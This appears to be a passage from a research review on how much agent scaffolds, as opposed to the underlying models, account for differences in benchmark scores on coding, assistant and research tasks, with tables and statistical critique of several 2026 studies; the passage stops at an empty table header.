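The best-known claim that scaffolds account for much of the variation is the Binding Constraint Thesis, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) defend in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, an ICML position paper. They define harness variance (HV) as the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, and model variance (MV) as the variance of different models' scores in one scaffold. The thesis is that on long tasks, among frontier models of similar strength, HV is often at least as large as MV.

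*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) proves that average HV exceeds average MV exactly when the scaffold part is larger than the model part, because the interaction adds the same amount to both. In the invented example, average HV is 13 squared points in both versions. Average MV is 68 with the original models and 8 with the closer ones, so the thesis holds only for the closer pair.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues base their argument for the thesis on the scaffold's control over what the model sees at each step. They say that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that noticing and recovering from mistakes still depend on the scaffold. Absorption threatens this part of the argument most directly, since reinforcement learning has already taught models to check and revise their own reasoning.

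The main experiment tested three models with each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each pair. The minimal scaffold kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool. The improved scaffold shortened the history, retrieved relevant earlier steps and retried failures. The full scaffold also checked each step and could roll back to an earlier state.

| Model (% solved) | Minimal | Improved | Full | Gain, minimal to full |
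|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |

Average HV was 7.8 times average MV. If the variation is split as in the invented example, the scaffold accounts for 88% of it, the model for 3% and their interaction for 9%.

The models account for a small share of the variation because of how the study was designed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say they chose these models because their coding scores on a public leaderboard were nearly equal (44.6 to 45.4). They also built the three scaffolds to differ in the features they expected to matter, and capped every run at 50 steps. That cap is tight. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent in the Shandong study, though on harder tasks. In the logs, runs in the minimal scaffold often found a plausible fix and then used up their steps.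 Some of the 10-point average gain may therefore come from using a limited number of steps well, and a higher limit could shrink it.

The ranking of the models changed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues take as evidence that model and scaffold interact. Three of those six changes depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of two runs. The two runs were surprisingly close, differing by at most one task in all nine pairs, whereas the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured would imply a typical difference of about 4 points on 100 tasks. The 10-point gain is too large and too consistent to be chance, but the rankings among the models are not reliable.

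The paper also cites public scores on SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues concede that different teams with different budgets built the public scaffolds, so these gaps can't be traced to a single cause.

They say their thesis doesn't cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is far stronger than the rest, and they don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 is general. Two of the four questions they leave open directly affect that ratio. First, "similar strength" has no firm definition, because the leaderboards used to judge it already include scaffold effects. Second, HV depends on which scaffolds researchers pick, and there is no agreed way to sample them.

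### Tables with stronger and weaker models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Eleven of the models attempted every task nine times in each of the five scaffolds. The paper reports the split in score variation for all eleven and for the five best. The last row shows the same calculation for the three best, using the paper's scores.

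| Models in the table | Range of model averages | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 18.8–62.5% | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Five best | 47.4–62.5% | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| Three best | 61.4–62.5% | 2% | 55% | 43% |

The scaffolds are the same in all these rows. The choice of model matters more when all eleven models are candidates, but the choice of scaffold matters more once the candidates are narrowed to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The large interaction in the last row comes mostly from Claude Code, where the two GPT models scored 7 to 8 points below their averages and Fable 5.2 scored slightly above its average.

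Scores on *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, also varied more between models than between scaffolds. Twelve models run in one scaffold, OpenClaw, passed between 4.3% and 21.1% of tasks, a spread of 16.8 points. GPT-5.5's pass rate varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three. Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice among well-engineered scaffolds.

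That ratio compares twelve models, some of them weak, with only three to five scaffolds, which tends to make the spread among models wider. It also leaves out GPT-5.4, which the paper's main results include. GPT-5.4 passed 20.5% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11.8% in ALE-Claw (a simplified rewrite of OpenClaw), and 7.2% in Codex CLI. That 13.3-point spread is almost as wide as the spread between models.

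The scaffold's share was also below 1% on Exgentic, an IBM benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that Exgentic's developers, Bandel and colleagues, ran five models in five agent architectures on six benchmarks without adapting the agents to each one. *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a blog post, attributes 28.2% of the variation to the model and 0.6% to the architecture. The remaining 71% comes from everything else, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from *ShellBench*, where Koc and colleagues averaged over tasks before dividing up the variation.

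Although the architecture accounted for 0.6% of the variation, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* notes that it still mattered within a model. If an architecture helps some models and hurts others, the effects cancel in its average and show up in the interaction between model and architecture instead. The blog post also notes that the agents started without any memory of earlier tasks, so the benchmark couldn't reward scaffolds that store experience.

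Wang and colleagues avoided very weak and very strong models. They ran five open-weight models with 26 to 120 billion parameters in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and chance for 18%. Average MV exceeded average HV in all four groups of tasks. Keeping only three of the five models reversed this for the group that tests retrieval from long patient histories, where HV rose from 0.64 to 1.45 times MV.

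### The same models and scaffolds on different tasks

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four scaffolds (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi and DeepAgents) with four models, four times per task. All four models attempted four of the benchmarks. The scaffold's share of the variation in average scores differs greatly among these benchmarks, although the models and scaffolds are the same.

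| Benchmark | What it tests | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | Service requests over several turns | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | Fixing 45 software issues | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning over long contexts | 9% | 67% | 23% |

On LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI came first with every model, beating the runner-up by 15 to 63 points. The experiment doesn't isolate the feature responsible, though one would expect a scaffold's handling of history to matter most when the context is long. MiniMax M3 solved 87.0% of LOCA-Bench in Codex CLI and 21.0% in OpenCode, but on SWE-bench-45 it did better in OpenCode, solving 62.8% compared with 30.6% in Codex CLI.

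*When Agents Fail* separately counts how often a run ends normally with a result the grader can read, which in some cases helps show whether the model or the scaffold caused a failure. In the medical study, too, scaffolds differed by up to 54 points in how often the agent gave an answer at all, but usually by 2 to 6 points in their scores on questions that every scaffold had answered.

On ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 averaged about 12 points out of 100 in Codex CLI and Pi, although nearly all of its runs there ended normally. In OpenCode it averaged 70.4, and 88% of its runs ended normally. An audit found that in 40.5% of the Pi runs, the model at some point described an intended action in its reasoning and then took no action. Runs with this fault scored barely lower than runs without it, so the 58-point gap still lacks an explanation.

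*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds the same dependence on tasks in leaderboard data, where how well a model or scaffold suits a particular task explains more of the variation than its average quality does. A developer could in principle choose a model and scaffold for each task, but would need to know in advance what the task demands.

### What leaderboards cannot show

Most people see these comparisons on public leaderboards, which seldom test every model in every scaffold. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard comes closer than most because it typically runs a model on each benchmark in both a specialised scaffold and a general-purpose one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that on its small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%.

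Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's data on 18 models and concluded that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do. Their initial regression, which predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of a run, explained 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

Two features of this method lead it to attribute more of the variation to the scaffold. Stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for price removes some of the difference between models. Most scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so the regression has a separate scaffold effect for nearly every benchmark but only one effect per model. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their results are relative to the general-purpose scaffold, which requires the model to take every action by writing Python. Any such split also depends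 on the choice of regression. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) tried eight statistical models that divide the variation differently and used cross-validation to pick one.

*How good is your harness?*, another ICML 2026 paper, finds that picking the best scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gained about as much as picking the best model. Some scaffolds also worked better with some models than with others. The comparison depends on how good the alternative scaffolds and models were.

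Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a corrected version of that benchmark. In mid-2026 its leaderboard listed six models both in their native scaffolds and in Terminus 2, a generic scaffold from the Terminal-Bench team. The team ran the tests itself.

| Model (% solved) | Native scaffold | Terminus 2 | Native lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 (Codex CLI) | 78.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 (Claude Code) | 80.4 | 2.7 |
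| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 (Claude Code) | 74.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4 | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. If these margins are standard errors, as their size suggests, the only gap more than twice its standard error is Gemini 3 Pro's, which favors the generic scaffold. The four Claude and GPT models all did better in their native scaffolds, and that pattern is less likely to be due to chance than any single gap. The average native lead over the six models is only 1.4 points, because Gemini 3 Pro's gap offsets most of the others.

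Besides design and familiarity, speed can give a model an advantage in its native scaffold. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that moving OpenAI models from Codex CLI to Terminus 2 lowered their scores by up to 29.9 points, and that allowing more time per task closed the gap. The models could do the work in Terminus 2 but ran out of time. On a leaderboard with one fixed time limit, this appears as a difference in accuracy.

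Guo and colleagues explain that official submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 must make five attempts per task and keep the standard limits on time, processors and memory. Submitters still choose the model, the scaffold and how much to spend on tokens within those limits. A company can tune its scaffold to one model and enter only that pair, so nobody sees how the scaffold would have done with a rival's model. Even the version 2.1 leaderboard has no entry for GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and lists GLM 5.1 only in Claude Code, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and GLM 5.1 in Claude Code is due to the scaffold.

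## Whether stronger models gain less from scaffolds than weaker ones

If training teaches models to do what scaffolds once did for them, stronger models should gain less from an elaborate scaffold than weaker models of the same period. Studies that run strong and weak models side by side support this for scaffold parts that supply a skill, such as a planning routine or ready-made tools. The prediction fails for parts that lift a limit on the run, such as a small context window, because stronger models make better use of the extra room. Whole scaffolds combine both kinds of parts, and comparisons of them show no steady trend.

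### Native scaffolds and a bare command line

Ramp, a company that sells finance software to businesses, ran coding models both in their native scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) noticed that the best models lost little in the generic scaffold and checked this across 13 models. micjm measured strength with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses.

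| Model | Intelligence Index | Native scaffold (% solved) | Command line only (% solved) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |

A straight line fitted to all 13 models has an R² of 0.304, so differences in the index account for about 30% of the variation in the losses. The p-value is 0.051, meaning that if strength made no difference, a slope at least this steep in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty. micjm promises to have run the test only once, which matters because running several tests makes it more likely that one will give a low p-value by chance.

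All twelve scores in the table are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that each is based on 500 graded attempts. If so, the losses of 9 to 10 points are far too large to be due to chance, but the other three changes could be noise.

The trend may have more to do with vendors than with strength. Each vendor's models run in a different native scaffold, so a line fitted to all 13 models also reflects differences between vendors in software and training. Comparing models from the same vendor avoids most of these differences. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra has twice the index of its GPT-6 Luna, but both lose 9.8 points, with an odds ratio of about 1.5 for each. The two Claude models lose almost nothing, although one is 10 index points above the other. The loss doesn't shrink with strength in either pair.

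OpenAI's models don't always depend this much on their native scaffold, either. On Arjmandi's private tasks, GPT-5.5 scored only about 1 point lower in deepagents than in OpenAI's own kit. But deepagents offers more than a command line, so both results can be right.

### Planning and typed tools

Native scaffolds differ from a bare command line in dozens of ways. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold with a fixed loop and safety checks, then varied its planning, tools and handling of context one at a time. They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3, an open-weight family (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters), plus Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each model ran in 22 settings on both SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, for a total of 176 combinations of model, setting and benchmark. The Nemotron models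 share a developer, so strength is the main difference between them.

With planning on, the scaffold asks the model for a task plan before it acts, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and adds the current plan to every prompt. Turning planning off removes all three. A separate comparison removed the typed tools for reading, searching and editing files and left the command line. The table shows how many points planning and the typed tools each added with a 128,000-token context window.

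| Points added | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, SWE-bench Verified | +11.6 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Planning, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +4.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Typed tools, SWE-bench Verified | +15.0 | +1.6 | −3.6 | +23.2 |
| Typed tools, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | +10.1 | +4.5 | −5.6 | −6.7 |

Planning raised the accuracy of the weakest model and made no detectable difference to the other three. Even the best of those three left about 31% of SWE-bench Verified unsolved, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain this result.

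A plan helped the weakest model mostly by keeping it from stopping early. Without one, 69% of its SWE-bench runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with a plan. The 550B model and Mistral stopped that early in only 1 to 2% of runs, with or without a plan. For them, planning mostly reduced repeated checks after an edit, which lowered the cost per SWE-bench task by about 30%. The weakest model's cost rose from $0.02 to $0.09 because its runs lasted long enough for it to do some work.

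Typed tools also help the 30B Nemotron model more than the 550B one, but part of the smaller model's gain comes from its dependence on tools it knew from training. When it had only the command line, it kept calling file tools that the scaffold no longer offered. These calls ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. The 550B model packed several operations into one shell command, and its SWE-bench runs cost about half as much without the typed tools.

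Mistral doesn't fit this pattern. With the full scaffold, it solved about as many SWE-bench tasks as the 550B model, but it lost 23 points without the typed tools, and a third of those runs ended without an edit. On Terminal-Bench it lost nothing, probably because it already did 72% of its work there through the shell. A model's gain from typed tools therefore depends on how it learned to edit code as well as on its strength.

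Fan and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of 2 or 3 points on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance. So could most of the differences on Terminal-Bench, where one task is worth 1.1 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, planning gave a significant gain only for the 30B model on SWE-bench Verified. The typed tools made a significant difference on SWE-bench Verified for the 30B and 550B models and Mistral, and on Terminal-Bench only for the 30B model.

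### Context management

Context management, the third part of the scaffold, shows the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues ran every model with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and five ways of handling a full window. The simplest is to end the run. The other four are to replace old tool outputs with short stubs, to do the same but let the model recall the originals, to summarise older history, or to combine all three. The table shows the average lead of those four strategies over ending the run, calculated from the paper's SWE-bench Verified scores.

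| Window (tokens) | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 120B | Nemotron 550B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 12.2 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 51.8 |
| 64,000 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| 96,000 | −0.2 | 5.0 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| 128,000 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

In the smallest context window, the gain rises steadily with model strength. The odds ratio also rises steadily, from 2.7 for the 30B model to about 18 for the 550B model. Without context management, most runs hit the limit while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. A strong model that gets past that point usually fixes the bug, while a weak one usually fails anyway.

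On Terminal-Bench, the trend does not appear within the Nemotron family. With the smallest context window, context management added 6 to 7 points at all three Nemotron sizes and 19 points for Mistral. The SWE-bench result still matters for the general question, because training can build planning into a model but can't remove a limit on its context window. That limit mostly stopped mattering at 128,000 tokens, and leading models now have larger windows, but longer tasks could fill those too.

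An elaborate addition, a tool for recalling removed outputs, helped none of the models. They never used it in more than half of the settings that offered it. Only the 30B model called the tool often, and in the setting where it made the most calls, it solved fewer tasks than without the tool.

### Instructions, specifications and tests

Much of what engineers add to a scaffold is text telling the model how to work. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) varied only that text. Its benchmark, HEAT-24, has 24 small tasks on a folder of twelve files, such as extracting a setting or fixing a bug. The agents had no tools. Every prompt contained all twelve files, and a program applied the changes the model wrote.

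The light prompt had two lines, one giving the model a role and one stating the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step process and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt had six stages, explicit success criteria and instructions for checking the result. Cho ran six models once on each task with each prompt, for 432 runs in all.

| Model (% solved) | Light | Balanced | Strict |
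|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8 | 95.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma4:e2B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning | 87.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.5:2B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 4.2 |

Cho concludes that the benefit of structure doesn't shrink steadily as models become more capable. Among the models the study classes as frontier, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with the longer prompts, while Qwen3.5-122B scored best with the strict prompt. But Qwen3.5-122B's lead with the strict prompt over the light one was only 4.2 points, which is one task in a single run.

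Gemini's drop is too large to be due to chance, but it looks more like a formatting problem than a loss of ability. All 18 of its failures with the longer prompts were answers in the wrong format, and it still solved every task that asked for a simple file edit or repair. Cho suggests that the detailed process led the model to describe its work when it should have returned only the requested data.

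Cho sorted the models into tiers by size and by how people run them, which don't always match ability. Gemma4:e2B has only about 2 billion parameters but solved 91.7% of the tasks with every prompt. The table above instead orders the models by their scores with the light prompt. In that order, the better of the two longer prompts changed the scores by −29, 0, 0, +4, +4 and +58 points, so the weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained nothing. Ordering the models this way biases the comparison toward the view that weak models gain more, because a model with an unluckily low light score will also show a larger gain, and the top models had almost no room to improve. Qwen3.5:2B's gain is still far too large to be luck, but it came only from the balanced prompt, and with the strict one the model was almost back to zero. LLaMA 3.2 gained next to nothing from either longer prompt.

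The software entrepreneur Naresh Jain tested a heavier kind of help in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (2026), published on the developer Martin Fowler's website. He had OpenAI's Codex build a web service that searches for products, calls an ordering system and publishes messages. He ran Codex at low reasoning effort with two models, ten times each with and without what he calls a behavioral harness, which added machine-readable specifications, worked examples, and tools for checking the service as the agent worked. He used 178 separate tests, which the agents never saw, to decide whether the finished service was acceptable.

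GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model, passed all 178 tests in all ten runs, both with and without the added harness. The harness increased Sol's average token use about 10.5 times and raised its average cost per run from $0.41 to $2.68. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, produced an acceptable service in 3 of 10 runs without the harness and in all 10 with it. If the harness made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. Luna with the harness cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it.

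Sol could not have improved on ten successes in ten runs. That result is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, so the harness might make Sol somewhat more reliable in a way that this test couldn't detect. Jain also used only one task, with an unusually detailed brief.

Luna was close to succeeding on its own. According to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent that blogs under its own name, even Luna's rejected services passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. The mistakes included the wrong response code when an order timed out, an unexpected header on the published messages, and the wrong name for the setting that holds a password-like key. Sol got all of these right from the brief alone, so the brief contained enough information. The specifications and checks mainly made Luna follow it consistently. Jain tested the specifications and checks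 only together, so it is unclear which helped more.

*Fragments* (2026), a column on the same website, argues that work on scaffolds is worthwhile for now because it reduces token use and makes weaker models useful. Jain's test supports the second reason but not the first, since the harness increased token use with both models.

### Easy and hard questions

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a controlled comparison outside coding, found that a strong model can gain more from scaffolds than a weak one. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require web research, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. One hypothesis was that three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would vary less between scaffolds than two mid-tier ones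 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

Starace compared three scaffolds. ReAct is the ordinary loop, in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles: dividing up the task, carrying out the pieces with tools, and reviewing progress. Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without using tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

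Each pairing made three attempts at each of 53 questions from the easiest level, Level 1, and 86 from Level 2. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold. The first two columns leave out attempts that ended in a particular technical error, and the last counts them as wrong.

| Best minus worst (points) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, errors counted as wrong |
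|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easy questions, the gap shrinks as the Claude models get stronger, as Starace predicted. On the harder questions it doesn't, and Opus has the widest gap of any model. In a statistical test over both levels, scaffolds affected the models differently, but mostly because Opus gained more than the others from the two planning scaffolds. GPT-5.5 varied little at either level.

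The technical error makes the Claude figures less reliable. When a Claude model fetched a web page, Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the software could not read, and the attempt failed. This happened mostly to Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds on Level 2, so counting the errors as wrong answers makes those scaffolds look worse than they were. Leaving them out could make the scaffolds look better than they were, because questions that need more web pages may also be harder. Opus finished only 82% of its Level 2 attempts in Planner-Actor-Rater, and its true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points. The gap does not fall steadily with model strength in either Level 2 column. At Level 1 it does, but only after the correction, because Sonnet had the smallest gap of the three before it.

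Haiku's large gap at Level 1 reflects how much its score varied between scaffolds, not how much scaffolding helped. It scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, about half its best score, and neither planning scaffold clearly beat ReAct. The gap therefore declined at Level 1 mostly because an unsuitable scaffold hurt the weakest model more than the strongest.

On Level 2, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and about 84% with each of the two planning scaffolds. Tools may explain much of this gap, because ReAct had a web browser while the planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Comparing the two planning scaffolds is fairer because they had the same tools. Gemini scored 86.0% with Planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, so at least one strong model was still sensitive to how its scaffold organised the work.

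Starace had planned to leave reasoning on for all models but ran them without it to limit costs. This matters more than the study's other flaws for the question of absorption. In the Shandong study, Claude Code seemed to make up for the missing reasoning of one Qwen model. The 28 points may likewise come from a planning scaffold restoring some of an ability that Opus had already gained in training. Starace also treated giving the models no reasoning instruction as switching reasoning off, but some models reason by default. If GPT-5.5 or Gemini did so, that would help explain why the planning scaffolds added less to them.

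Small gaps in this study are also close to noise. If scores vary as much between runs as they do on SWE-bench Verified, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by chance by about 4.5 points at Level 1 and 3.5 at Level 2. The gaps for GPT-5.5 are hardly larger. Starace notes that the confidence interval for GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap just excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real effect because a difference between best and worst can never be negative.

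Starace's prediction that planner-then-executor would help most on tasks with attached files also failed. After the correction for errors, this wasn't true of any model at either level. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all of the Level 2 file tasks with ReAct, so they had no room to improve, while Haiku solved few either way. The test had only 16 such questions.

### One agent or several

Planner-Actor-Rater also tests whether several agents lose their advantage over one as the single agent improves. On Level 2, excluding technical errors, it beat ReAct by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, but by only 6 for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that the advantage depends on the model's family, not its strength.

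Another possible reading is that the single agent's success on the task at hand predicts the gain from a scaffold better than the model's general reputation does. In ReAct, Opus solved 56% of the Level 2 questions, Gemini about 69%, and GPT-5.5 at least 76%. The advantage of three roles over one shrinks in that order. A ceiling on scores doesn't explain this, because the share of failures removed shrinks too. The three-role scaffold removed about 64% of the failures that Opus had in ReAct, 19% of Gemini's and no more than about 7% of GPT-5.5's. The comparison has the same weaknesses as before, because ReAct used different tools and reasoning was probably off for some of the models and perhaps not for others. It also covers only three models.

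Using several agents seems to help by catching mistakes. Averaged over the five models, Level 2 attempts that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer 57% of the time with Planner-Actor-Rater, compared with 38% with ReAct. ReAct also made more tool calls, 22 per attempt against about 9. Starace suggests that the rater might notice an error and send the work back, but didn't test that. Planner-then-executor, which has no rater, recovered in 51% of cases, so a written plan may account for most of the improvement.

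The extra roles don't reliably save money either. Planner-Actor-Rater with Sonnet was the most expensive pairing on Level 2, at $1.20 per correct answer, or $0.97 excluding technical errors. Gemini with Planner-then-executor was the cheapest, at $0.23, and also the most accurate.

A very weak model may be unable to use a second agent. *Harnesses pay where models vary* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model with 9 billion parameters could ask Claude Opus 4.8 for advice while setting up software to run a model. The advice made no significant difference, whether the small model had to request it or received it unasked, even after reinforcement learning to teach it to use the advisor. According to the commentary, Anthropic's explanation is that the small model didn't know what to ask, and the company expects better results from a large model that directs small ones.

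## How the gain has changed over successive model generations

Comparing strong and weak models from the same period gives only indirect evidence about change over time. A more direct test compares the same scaffolds on the same tasks as new models come out. Leaderboards and repeated tests have provided several partial series of such comparisons since 2024. In the coding series, the elaborate scaffold's lead over a simple one has mostly shrunk. The lead has grown on a benchmark of puzzle games, and it seemed to grow on a benchmark about reproducing research until researchers corrected the tasks.

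### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

At the end of 2024, a good scaffold could nearly double a model's score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages. The model solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The paper calls this a difference in elicitation, meaning how well a setup draws out a model's abilities. The best scaffolds gave the model more tools or computation, and often built in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying.

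Pimpale and colleagues expected the gap to last. They forecast benchmark scores by extrapolating leading models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Their forecast for January 2026 was 54% in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best ones, a gap of 33 points. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in the setup Anthropic used for its published score, a gap of 4 points. The forecast was 23 points too low for the simple scaffold and 6 too high for the best one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for reasoning models, which spend more computation on each answer. Such models may do some of what the retry prompts used to do.

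The scores for Opus 4.5 come from a table in which Guo and colleagues collected public results for successive models. Without the vendors' own scores, the spread between scaffolds falls from 20.0 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6% to 53.6%) to 10.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 (73.2% to 77.6%).

The spreads at both ends of this series are unreliable. The 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, and Anthropic released an improved model under the same name that October. The other five scores appear to come from the October version and range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of only 4.6 points. At the other end, the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the 77.6% to Opus 4.5, so that spread mixes two models. The number of scaffolds also falls from six to three, which tends to narrow the spread.

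The gain over mini-SWE-agent is a better measure because that minimal scaffold stays the same. For each model, the next table compares the mini-SWE-agent score with the best other score that Guo and colleagues list. It also shows the gain in the two ways that depend less on the ceiling.

| Model (% solved) | mini-SWE-agent | Best other score | Gain (points) | Odds ratio | Share of failures removed |
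|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 | 1.57 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 | 1.44 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 1.31 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 4.1 | 1.28 | 18% |

The gain shrinks on all three measures, though less on the last. But these figures come from public reports with different settings, which affect the results. The 76.8% for Opus 4.5 comes from a run with extended reasoning. At medium reasoning, the same model in mini-SWE-agent solved 74.4%. With that figure, the gain in points still shrinks, to 6.5, but the share of failures removed is 25%, slightly more than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

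Controlled tests by Liu and Han extend the series to 2026, with a gain of 2 points for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 already solved 93% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, so the benchmark can show little more about whether scaffolds help the strongest models.

The oldest rows of the table also include Agentless, a scaffold that runs a fixed program in which the model locates the fault, writes a repair and checks it, without choosing its own steps. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 38.8% of the tasks and SWE-agent's open-ended loop solved 23.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Agentless solved 50.8%, and a loop with shell and editing tools solved 49.0%. The two loops were not identical, so some of the change may come from better tools. The smaller gap is still what one would expect if the newer model needed less help organising its work.

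### Codex CLI and a bare command line

SWE-Bench Pro leaves more room for improvement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs all models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks in Terminus 2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. To check this setup, it also ran OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, their native scaffold. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus 2, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 4 points higher. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 gained much more from Codex CLI than the full-size model did.

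| Model (% solved) | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI | Lead (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
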